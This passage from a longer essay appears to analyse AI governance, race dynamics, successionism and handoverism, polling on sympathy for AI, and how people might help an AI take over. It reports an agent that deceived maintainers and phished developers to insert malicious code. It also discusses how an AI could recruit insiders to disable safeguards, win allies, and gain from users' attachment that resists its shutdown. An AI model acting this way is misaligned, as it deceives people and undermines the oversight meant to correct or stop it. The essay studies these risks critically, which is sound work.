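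In September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the usual reason for not pausing AI development: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

Governments have readily agreed on AI policies that require little of them. In February, 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration in New Delhi calling for secure and trustworthy AI, but it contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). At the same summit, the American delegation argued for rejecting global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*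 (2026). The G20 countries later agreed unanimously on non-binding principles that favour light regulation and no new regulatory agencies.

Relations between Washington and Beijing improved in one respect when they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. China announced the dialogue after a summit in May, but CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* found no matching American statement. Both governments confirmed it on 26 September, after another summit. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that they also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and planned talks for November. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), however, the dialogue is called a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the American text and an "AI Dialogue" in the Chinese one.

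The channel could prevent a disaster. Hugging Face didn't know whose AI agents had attacked it until OpenAI told it. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, a quick explanation through the channel might keep China from treating the attack as an act of war. This gives both governments a reason to keep the channel open, even if each suspects the other of hiding things. A promise to limit training would be much harder to keep, because either government could gain by secretly breaking it.

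### Dominance, extinction and replacement

Governments may fail to limit AI because they can't trust each other, or because they disagree about what AI will do. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, sort experts' expectations into three doctrines:

- The *dominance doctrine* holds that whoever first builds superintelligence will be able to control it, and that even a small lead will grow, as in Bostrom's argument, into a decisive strategic advantage.
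- The *extinction doctrine* agrees that superintelligence would be extremely powerful, but holds that its makers would lose control of it, which would probably kill everyone or leave people permanently powerless.
- The *replacement doctrine* holds that AI will take over much of the work people do, but won't let one state dominate the rest or end human civilisation.

Many experts hedge between these views. Two of the paper's authors work for ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, so supporters of the other doctrines might describe their views differently. But the paper identifies an important disagreement between believers in dominance and believers in extinction, which is whether anyone will learn to control superintelligence in time. The two groups mostly agree about how powerful it would be and how quickly it could arrive.

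That disagreement can change what a state should do. Suppose two equally strong states can each race to build superintelligence or stop. Controlling the only superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, being ruled by the other state is worth 0, and both stopping is worth 60 to each. If one or both race, the winner loses control with probability *q*, in which case both get 0. The table shows one state's expected payoff.

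| | The other state stops | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 60 | 0 |
| **Race** | 100(1 − q) | 50(1 − q) |

Under the dominance doctrine, *q* is close to 0. Racing is then better whatever the other state does, so both race and expect 50, although each could get 60 if both stopped. They need a treaty with penalties large enough to deter cheating.

If both states believe the extinction doctrine and put *q* at 0.9, racing against a state that has stopped is worth only 10. Neither would want to cheat on an agreement to stop, so they need inspections to reassure each other more than they need penalties. In this example, cheating becomes worse than keeping the agreement when *q* passes 0.4, because 100(1 − *q*) is then less than 60.

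Suppose that one state puts *q* at 0.9 and the other puts it at 0. The second state races whatever the first does. The first has an expected payoff of 5 if it races too and 0 if it stops, so it also races, although it thinks the race will probably end in disaster. Inspections wouldn't help, because the second state isn't hiding anything. The first state would have to offer the second a better deal or persuade it that control was unlikely.

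The numbers are invented, and the table leaves out that a race may make it harder to keep control. But the table shows how people who fear extinction can keep building the technology, and why one government that believes in dominance can be enough to keep a race going. Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI fits the dominance doctrine.

To those who see AI mainly as a way to get richer, a state that develops it quickly does no great harm and has little reason to stop. The G20's AI principles make sense on this view. The governments that agreed to them may have done so because they don't believe in the danger, rather than because they failed to coordinate.

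Even under the dominance doctrine, most people have less reason to race than their leaders do. Amadori and colleagues point out that whoever controlled a superintelligence could seize power from inside the winning state, for example through a secret backdoor an engineer had put in the system. Citizens might therefore lose their democracy even if their country won the race.

### The ozone layer and COVID-19 vaccines

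Earlier global threats show that agreeing about a danger doesn't guarantee cooperation, and that cooperation can begin without such agreement. When 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists had not yet confirmed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The treaty at first required members only to halve their use of the main CFCs, but they tightened it as the evidence improved. Every country in the United Nations has since joined, and they have phased out nearly 99% of the substances the treaty bans.

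Countries had unusually strong incentives to comply with the Montreal Protocol, the treaty restricting CFCs. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that complying would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. It expected benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if no other country complied, so the United States had good reason to act alone. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes for CFCs, and the treaty's trade restrictions gave other countries a reason to join.

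Cooperation on COVID-19 vaccines was less encouraging. Governments disagreed about lockdowns, but nearly all wanted vaccines. About 190 countries and territories joined COVAX, a scheme to buy doses together and share them fairly. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than 1 billion. By then, around three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries.

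COVAX couldn't stop its richer members from buying vaccines directly from manufacturers, and many had ordered far more than they needed. India, whose factories were supposed to supply much of the scheme, restricted exports in spring 2021 when its own epidemic became severe. A government that put its own citizens first got vaccines to them sooner, and COVAX's almost universal membership did little to reduce the temptation to do so.

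A state could gain a great deal by leaving an agreement to slow AI, so in this respect a slowdown would resemble COVAX more than the Montreal Protocol. *The Tragedy of Productivity* compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and finds it harder to control in eight ways, including verification and the lack of substitutes. As evidence that competition defeats good intentions, it cites the war in Ukraine, where each side went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. But two countries already at war are a poor guide to what rivals at peace might agree to. Verification may also be easier than the paper suggests, as long as the most advanced models still need huge data centres full of specialised chips.

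AI chips could do what trade restrictions did in the Montreal Protocol. A coalition that controlled their supply could sell them only to countries that accepted inspections and limits on AI. The United States already has some of this power, as its chip rules show. But it is using that power to stay ahead of China, and China can't get the rules lifted by agreeing to a joint slowdown.

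## The case some people make for handing over to AI

Governments and companies that refuse to slow AI down usually say they want people to stay in control of it. Some people in and around the industry instead think AI will take charge of the future, and that this could be acceptable or even good. They differ in their reasons and in what they expect to happen to everyone else.

| View | What happens to people | What controls the future |
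|---|---|---|
| **Successionism** | They may die out | AI that is better than we are |
| **Effective accelerationism** | Supporters disagree | Whatever wins in open competition |
| **Merging** | They become partly or wholly machine | Enhanced people, perhaps together with AI |
| **Handoverism** | They live on, ideally very well | One or more benevolent AIs |

What these people want may differ from what is good for them. A researcher who would be content for AI to replace humanity would presumably die along with the rest of us if it did. He may share his neighbours' interests without sharing their aims, and people often choose sides according to their aims.

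### AI as a worthy successor

The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would outgrow their makers, and he saw this as a kind of inheritance. In *Robot* (1999), he proposed that we give these offspring every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

Richard Sutton, who in 2025 received the Turing Award, the highest in computer science, also compares AIs to children. He asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes him from an essay by David A. Price in the Wall Street Journal. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* covers the same essay, but its headline goes further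 than Sutton did, because accepting an outcome is different from hoping for it.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, campaigns for the idea. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium he organised in New York in September 2025 on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. Faggella compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. He asks why we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further, and have experiences and moral values we can't imagine.

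The argument starts from the common belief that happiness and suffering matter no matter who has them. Few of us would mind, either, if our distant descendants were as different from us as we are from the first primates. If there could be far more AIs than people, with far richer lives, then keeping humans in control permanently might waste most of the good that the future could contain. In 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page argued for letting digital minds take over and accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for disagreeing.

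But even if all this is true, it doesn't follow that anyone has to die. It gives us a reason to create new minds and perhaps to let them lead. People could still keep one planet, and a civilisation spread across the galaxy would lose little by that.

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery rejects the argument for a different reason. In a 2025 post, *Why I Am Not a Successionist*, she accepts that it would be hard to defend the theory that only biological humans have value. She opposes succession because she prefers her own kind, much as people prefer their own families. She wouldn't agree to have her relatives killed or sterilised so that kinder, cleverer and happier beings could take their place. She could accept very gradual change if each generation endorsed the next, because then nobody would be replaced at any particular moment.

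People have also used preference for their own kind to excuse racism, and AIs could use the same reasoning to prefer other AIs. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander, a widely read essayist, bases his reply on rights instead. He imagines an advanced alien fleet coming to kill us and take Earth's resources. He thinks even Page would want us to fight back, and that this would be no more "speciesist" than it was racist of Native Americans to resist English colonists. He also thinks beings that want to take our lives and property are less superior than they believe.

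Alexander could accept AI successors that were conscious, were distinct individuals, and cared about things like art, science and philosophy, especially if they didn't replace us by force. An AI that turned the galaxy into paperclips might meet none of these conditions, and he doesn't expect AIs he would be comfortable with to appear by default.

Much therefore depends on what counts as "worthy". In an episode of Faggella's podcast *The Trajectory*, Joe Carlsmith suggests that the successor should be a wiser civilisation that uses AI, and such a civilisation needn't exclude people.

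### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began online in 2022. Vox reports that its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, calls it a "meta-religion" based on faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. On this view, the best thing people can do is develop AI as fast as possible. Verdon has written that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

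The investor Marc Andreessen, who has named e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", makes a more practical case. According to *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, he expects advanced AI to bring a golden age of abundance rather than kill us, and fears that regulators will stifle it. This case is stronger than Verdon's because if AI would cure diseases, delaying it would leave people sick for longer. Also, nobody knows enough to plan the development of intelligence, and anyone with the power to stop AI everywhere could abuse it.

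The cosmic version is weak because a tendency in nature doesn't tell us what we should do, just as gravity pulling buildings down doesn't give us a reason to demolish them. The practical version assumes that competition will keep benefiting people, which is doubtful if, as in Mohseni's model, AI comes to depend on people less.

It is also easy to overstate how many e/acc sympathisers want people replaced. OpenAI's Sam Altman once told Verdon on X that "you cannot outaccelerate me", but *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman now calls a gradual handover of society to AI a "terrible idea". People can support e/acc because they dislike regulation, without caring whether humans or AI control the future.

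### Merging with machines

Some people hope to avoid the choice between human and AI control by merging humans with AI. If people can't keep up with AI as they are, they might be able to after merging with it. Musk has said he founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, to help humanity do this. One biologist at Faggella's symposium told Vox's reporter that AI should work out how to merge with us and then control both its own evolution and ours. He expected only a select group of people to make it through.

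In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Alexander doubts that people will merge with AI by default. People have never merged with their swords, guns or cars, even where surgery could have done it. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, teams of people and chess programs could beat programs alone, but today the human adds nothing. By the time anyone can rewire a whole brain, people may have nothing to add in other fields either. But choosing goals is different from choosing chess moves, so a person might still contribute goals to a merged system that no longer needed their skill.

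In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) argues that the debate has the wrong target, because the label obscures a much larger group in Silicon Valley who reject successionism but still want posthumans to take over from our species. They want these posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves, perhaps with minds uploaded to computers, rather than AIs with no ancestral link to us. Some of them say ordinary people could live alongside the posthumans. Torres finds this implausible, because posthumans would have no use for ordinary people and would want the resources those people use up.

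Torres is right that someone can oppose AI successors and still welcome the end of the species. But the prediction that posthumans would get rid of us doesn't show that everyone who hopes for radical enhancement wants that to happen. Torres includes Dario Amodei partly because Amodei has written that AI might lengthen lives and increase human intelligence, but Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never publicly say our species should die out.

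People who hope to become posthuman would have a strong reason to fight an AI that took over without them, but less reason to protect people who stayed as they are.

### Handing power to a benevolent AI

Handoverism offers living people more than the other views do. Alexander distinguishes it from successionism in a recent essay, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: ‘Handoverism’*. Successionists want AI to rule even if that tramples human interests. Handoverists put human interests first, but think that aligned AIs in positions of control may serve those interests best. Alexander finds this plausible, and says almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism.

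Alexander sketches several forms a handover could take. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, says he seems to prefer one in which people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit". *AI 2040*, a proposal whose authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a slower route. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, summarises it as people first solving the alignment problem and then willingly giving trustworthy AIs all the power.

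Supporters often start with self-driving cars. Once the evidence shows that the cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. If AI could also prevent wars or allocate medicine better than any official, people would die because we refused to let it. The commitment problem gives rival states another reason to hand over decisions, since two governments that can't trust each other's promises might both trust an AI that neither could corrupt.

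But a self-driving car goes where its passenger asks, whereas a governing AI would also decide society's goals. Its makers also couldn't test it on millions of civilisations before trusting it with ours. Ruxandra Teslo asks how anyone could confirm that such an AI was benevolent, and at what point most of humanity would get to consent.

The benefit to rival states also depends on giving up the best safeguard, which is people's ability to take back control. If either government could dismiss the AI whenever it disliked a decision, the arrangement would bind them little better than a treaty does. But without that ability, people couldn't undo the handover if they had misjudged the AI. The handover would then be an AI takeover, even if everyone had voted for it and it turned out well.

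Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, gives small examples of what people might lose even if the AI ruled well. After a couple of days of prompting an AI, a friend of Zhou's set a world record for a computer-assisted run through a Pokémon game the friend had never run before. Zhou had earlier written that, partly because of AI, his own artistic skills would always be minimal.

Many people who expect a handover don't want one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says the AI industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force behind society. In a lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Ball rejects the consensus and argues against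 it in *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay adapted from the lecture.

Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that most AI companies know a handover to AI is a bad solution but have no better one. The OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak suggests using aligned AIs to monitor and restrain misaligned ones, but this would require a cap on the speed of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or implement one. Mowshowitz sees only one alternative that is no worse than a handover, which is not to build superintelligence.

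### Whether a human dictator would be worse

Some people want neither an AI nor a person to take over the world, but would prefer the AI if it had to be one of them. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson compares rule by an AI with rule by a person who has used AI to seize the world. He leans towards thinking the AI would be less bad.

Davidson argues that evolution and daily life have often rewarded people for selfishness, while developers train AIs to be kind and can monitor them much more closely. Someone who would seize the world is also likely to be unusually ruthless, and might be vengeful or sadistic. An AI would probably be neither, and would be less likely to make a stupid, catastrophic mistake.

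The difficulty is that an AI that seizes power isn't a typical AI. Suppose we score rulers from 0 to 10 for how well they would treat everyone. If 90% of AIs would score 8 and the rest 0, while 80% of people would score 6 and the rest 2, the average would be 7.2 for AIs and 5.2 for people. But if only the worst of each kind seize power, an AI ruler would score 0 and a human ruler 2.

Davidson replies that the AIs that seize power might not be the ones with the worst values. Training could make an AI kind but fail to make it obedient. If one in nine of the kind AIs also seized power, the average AI ruler would score 4, and the comparison would favour AI again.

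Davidson points out that future training may reward productivity more than kindness. The good behaviour of current models is also weak evidence about a system that hides its plans, because such a system would have good reason to seem nice.

This argument compares two disasters by human moral standards, and someone who accepts it can work to prevent both. It isn't successionism, because it doesn't claim that AI should replace us or that its rule would be good. But it could affect which side people take. An official who expected a general to stage a coup might help an AI stop him and then be unable to stop the AI. An AI looking for allies could make the same argument, as the fictional Agent-4 does about the United States.

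### Who holds these views

According to Vox, people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that help shape US AI policy attended Faggella's symposium. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company said it would be acceptable for humans not to survive, because AIs have learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on. This is good evidence that such views exist inside the companies, but we can infer little from it about how common they are there, since Faggella chose the guests and some of them preferred merging with AI to being replaced by it.

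Teslo, a scientist and writer, had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she published her essay. An AI developer at a big laboratory told her that rule by a benevolent AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other once superintelligence exists, and that he feared extinction more. Teslo found successionism uncommon and handoverism alarmingly common. Parekh reports her guess that 30–40% of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of handoverism. She based that guess on conversations rather than a survey.

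In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit offers an explanation for why successionism spreads near AI companies. Many people there know the arguments that AI could end in disaster, yet they work to make it more powerful. This is uncomfortable, so they are drawn to stories in which they are heroes on the right side of history and the future will be good. Successionism provides such a story by turning the feared disaster into humanity's purpose. Kulveit expects the pressure to grow as advanced AI gets closer.

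The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that successionism is false. Kulveit argues for that separately. A similar story could explain why people fear AI, since believing that one knows a terrible secret can be exciting. Kulveit notes that people can also relieve the discomfort by telling themselves that the risk is small or that it is better for the good guys to get there first.

A dispute about Anthropic shows how hard it can be to establish what people in the industry believe. Citing unnamed sources, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some employees agree that humanity will, and often should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Amodei, Anthropic's chief, had said that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. He later called it absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender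 their free will, and distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it finish a task such as designing a drug. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he didn't address his earlier remarks.

In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) points to more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz, by contrast, finds Amodei's denial consistent with his public record. The evidence is harder to judge because Anthropic's competitors benefit if the public thinks the company wants AI to rule. Amodei's distinction is real, but it may not settle much, because a society that handed over one task after another could lose control without ever deciding to. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics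 or science.

People also disagree about Musk's views. On 5 October 2026, he wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer, loads the main system and then has little left to do. The AI critic Gary Marcus concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Teslo thinks Musk has come to accept the possibility, and Parekh calls him resigned.

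Musk doesn't say in the post what should happen to people once the machines have set off. Mills reports that Musk also expects us to become "like pet Labradors" to superintelligence, which implies that we survive. The post is therefore better evidence that he could accept AI being in charge than that he wants humanity to end. Either view would matter, because he runs a company that builds some of the most advanced models.

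### What this means for a takeover

People who think AI should eventually rule have no particular reason to help the first AI that tries. Faggella wants a *worthy* successor, and Alexander rejects any that would take over by force. Most misaligned AIs would fail both tests, so a sincere successionist might report one to the authorities. To get successionists' help, the AI would have to convince them that it deserved to win, which may be easier than convincing people who think no AI could deserve to.

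People who accept these arguments might also help bring about a handover without choosing any particular AI. Someone who sees AIs as our children, and so thinks it is wrong to keep an off-switch for them, may put less effort into building one. An engineer who thinks a handover is inevitable may give an AI system more access than it needs, and a manager who agrees may not object.

A few sympathisers with access to critical systems matter more than a large number without it. In an interview summarised by Zershaaneh Qureshi, the writer Jasmine Sun argues that so few people can build the most advanced AI that their personal beliefs may affect decisions for all of civilisation. Suppose 20 people at a company can each disable a critical safeguard, and each has an independent 2% chance of being willing to do so for an AI. The chance that at least one is willing is about 33%. If disabling the safeguard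 takes two people, the chance that at least two are willing is about 6%.

A rule that requires two people would protect less if people who favor handing over to AI cluster in the same groups, and Kulveit's account suggests that they do. Friends on the same team may have reached the same conclusions together. The AI would still have to find them without alerting anyone else, but some people make this easier by announcing their views on X.

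A convinced successionist would have little reason to join a coalition against AI rule, even one that was sure to succeed. Someone who expects a handover without welcoming it, like the builder who told Teslo that he could see no other option, might join gladly if he thought the coalition could work. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Teslo says some people in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. A government that imposed a slowdown might therefore find supporters inside the companies it was restraining.

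## Surveys and recorded cases of people siding with AI

Successionists are probably a small minority, and an AI that needed human help wouldn't have to rely on them. Other people might help it for money, out of affection or by mistake, and many more might not resist. Pollsters rarely ask about this directly. The nearest evidence comes from surveys about AI rights, AI in government and trust in AI, and from what some people have done when an AI system needed their help.

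### What people tell pollsters

Two projects supply most of the figures that suggest sympathy for AI. The Sentience Institute, a research group, has asked Americans about the moral status of AI since 2021 in its AIMS survey. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) describes the latest wave. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* summarises seven rounds of dialogues in 2025 with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* gives details of the fourth round.

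Other polls find more wariness. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reports a British poll, and the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* describes a much larger international one. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, polled Americans in autumn 2025. The table paraphrases the questions.

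| Statement | Who answered, and when | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient AI should have legal rights | Americans, 2023 (AIMS) | 38% |
| Developing sentient AI should be banned | 1,099 Americans, November–December 2024 (AIMS) | 66% |
| AI could make better decisions for me than my government representatives | 1,052 people in 68 countries, May 2025 | Nearly 38% |
| Superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or never be built | 2,000 Americans, autumn 2025 | 64% |
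| AI is dangerous and should not be used in the public sector | Over 2,000 British adults, reported December 2025 | 41% |
| I am unwilling to trust AI | Over 48,000 people in 47 countries, from November 2024 | More than half |

People can support AI rights without wanting AI to have power. Someone who thinks a machine could suffer has good reason to oppose building one, and so can favour both legal rights for such machines and a ban on creating them. Support for a ban has also grown, from 58% in 2021. But in the 2024 wave, 17% of Americans thought sentient AI already existed and another 38% weren't sure. Some of these people might object if a company wanted to delete a model they believed was conscious.

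The result about government representatives is weaker than it looks. People who think little of politicians may agree that AI *could* decide better without wanting to put it in charge. The Collective Intelligence Project also reports that 58% of people trust chatbots more than their elected representatives. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) describes this finding differently, with 58% trusting their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusting elected officials to do so. If that version is right, the share who trust their chatbot but not their officials could be anywhere from 30% to 58%, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

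In the same dialogues, 55% of participants trusted AI chatbots, but only about 34% trusted AI companies. This gap may help explain why the Melbourne study found so much more distrust, since "AI" in general can make people think of corporations and job losses rather than a chatbot that has helped them. People who agree to join a dialogue run with AI software are also probably more comfortable with AI than most.

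In the United States, more people expect federal AI rules not to go far enough (41%) than expect them to go too far (27%), according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

We know much less about whether AI researchers would accept the replacement of humanity. Surveys usually measure how likely they think a disaster is, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might dread it or accept it. A survey about replacement would have to define it carefully, because some people wouldn't say that humanity had lost power if its AI successors still acted on human preferences.

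### Why a poll is a poor guide to conduct

Helping or resisting an AI could lose someone a job or worse, a risk that answering a pollster doesn't carry. Kalyvas's Vietnamese farmer, whom both sides counted as a supporter, would have been hard to classify with a questionnaire. Something similar already happens at work. In the Collective Intelligence Project dialogues, 75% of employees said their employers expected them to use AI at least weekly, and presumably many do, whatever they think of it.

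The choice of sample matters too. Pauketat and colleagues put the AIMS questions to a second group of 1,510 Americans from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. In this group, 57% supported the ban on sentient AI, compared with 66% of the main sample, and the two groups differed significantly on 82% of the questions. Differences in age, income, politics and experience with AI didn't reliably explain the gap. If changing the panel can move a result by nine percentage points, we can't use a poll to tell whether 1% or 3% of people would help an AI take power.

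Rare behaviour is especially hard to measure in polls because some people answer carelessly or as a joke. Suppose 1% of people really would help an AI, and another 4% tick boxes at random, so that half of them say yes. The poll will show about 3% willing to help, and two-thirds of those will have answered at random. Errors this large occur in real polls. In a 2022 experiment by the Pew Research Center, 12% of the under-30s in an online opt-in poll said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

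### Help for pay

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for errands such as collecting a package or inspecting a shop. It invites customers to "Give your AI a body" and advertises more than 787,000 worker profiles.

The actual market is far smaller. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 tasks publicly visible on 20 February. Customers had posted 99 of them through software channels rather than the web page. A person can write a script that posts jobs, so this doesn't prove that an AI was the employer. An account called "Cursor Agent" advertised parts of a programming job, and one called "Clawdia" wanted an urgent delivery, but Mehta and Deshkumar couldn't rule out a human behind either.

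By 31 May the site had grown slightly. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found 779 genuine tasks there, more than half of them already cancelled. Only 72 tasks in the study had a label naming an agent or bot as the employer, and these came from 20 account names. One rival site had a single listing and another had none.

Willing workers seem easy to find. The 303 tasks in February, which offered a median payment of $25, had attracted 50,953 applications. But customers had marked only 37 tasks as complete, and 35 of those listed no worker as having filled the job. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter describes earning nothing.

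Some of the work was dubious. Mehta and Deshkumar found people offering money for fraudulent accounts, location scouting and standing in for someone else, the last at a median of $60 an hour. Simple keyword rules picked out 52 suspicious tasks with one false alarm, but the site wasn't using any such filter.

Applicants couldn't reliably tell whom they would be working for. The site's data listed the employer as human in 300 of the 303 cases, including all 99 that came through software. Workers also see the task but not its purpose, so an AI could split a harmful plan into errands that each look innocent. Almost half the tasks in YeckehZaare's sample required someone to act in the physical world, and 31% asked workers to prove their identity, though those workers may learn almost nothing about their employer.

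### Help from attachment

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model that many users found unusually warm, with GPT-5. Users protested so strongly that the company soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. In its retirement notice, OpenAI (2026) said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to newer models.

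The protesters used the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 of their English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o model, users mourn loss of their romantic companion*, over 33% of the posts described the chatbot as more than a tool, and 22% as a companion. Attachment may vary by culture. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) reports language of attachment in 78% of Japanese posts about the change and 38% of English ones.

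Some users' grief turned into organised politics. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorts roughly 57,000 posts by theme and finds 6,262 about collective action and 5,566 about users' rights and the governance of AI. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called GPT-4o's retirement the "unethical liquidation of a sophisticated cognitive asset". More than 20,000 people signed a petition. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that others tried to rebuild the model for themselves.

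Some users had also formed online groups around personas that chatbots had adopted during long conversations. They shared prompts that were supposed to bring a persona back on another system, and some wrote manifestos for AI rights. The number of people involved is hard to estimate, because one enthusiast with a chatbot can produce many posts.

These groups are small next to the number of people who use AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) quotes OpenAI's figure that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, or 100,000 out of every 100 million. This figure leaves out anyone who missed the model but didn't pay for access to it. By comparison, 11% of people in the Collective Intelligence Project's dialogues said they would consider a romantic relationship with an AI.

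GPT-4o's users campaigned lawfully for a product they liked, and they helped keep it in ChatGPT for another six months before OpenAI retired it anyway. There is no evidence that GPT-4o planned any of this, but an AI can benefit from loyalty without seeking it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model built to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement.

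If a company found that a popular model was dangerous, it could give users a much better reason for shutting it down than OpenAI gave for retiring GPT-4o. But some users might not believe it, since people tend to trust the chatbot more than the company. *The GPT-4o Shock* therefore recommends measuring users' attachment before and during a model's release, so that a company can anticipate when intervening will become politically infeasible.

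### Help through deception

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well AI agents could break into a simulated computer network. AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off filters that normally block hacking. Its *Incident Report* describes how one agent, running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5, tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source program.

A human maintainer had to approve any change to that program. According to the newsletter One Useful Thing, the agent realised this and began faking support for its proposal. It researched the maintainers, invented several people and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent phishing emails to real developers, according to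 The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*.

AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, mostly in one sustained effort by a single agent. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise by legitimate means. AISI also doesn't know how far the agent understood that the people it was deceiving were real. So the case shows that a current model can try to manipulate a stranger without being told to, but not how often one would in ordinary use.

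If the maintainer had given in, they would have thought they were helping fellow programmers, not an AI. Someone who hates AI could unwittingly help one in this way as much as someone who loves it. An AI could even pose as a campaign against AI and ask the campaign's supporters to sabotage a rival system.

But the maintainer refused to approve the code. A member of the public also suspected that it was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment built for such files. AISI's own security staff noticed unusual traffic and stopped the tests within an hour of the alert. These people needed only ordinary caution about strange code, not any view about AI takeover. They did better than the agents in OpenAI's July incident, none of which is known to have alerted a human. But AISI warns that several cases were only narrowly contained and depended on human vigilance, which may not be enough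 against a more capable agent.

### What an AI would need people for

How much harm collaborators could do depends on what the AI can't do for itself.

| What people provide | Example | How many people | What would reduce the need |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hands** | Moving equipment, repairing a power line | A few for a theft, millions to run an economy | Better robots |
| **Legal standing** | Opening a bank account, signing a lease | One for each company it uses | Laws that let AIs own property and make contracts |
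| **Access** | Approving code, disabling a safeguard | One or two in the right job | Owners giving AI systems those permissions |
| **Votes** | Blocking a law that would shut the AI down | Thousands in a close election, often millions | Power that doesn't depend on elections |

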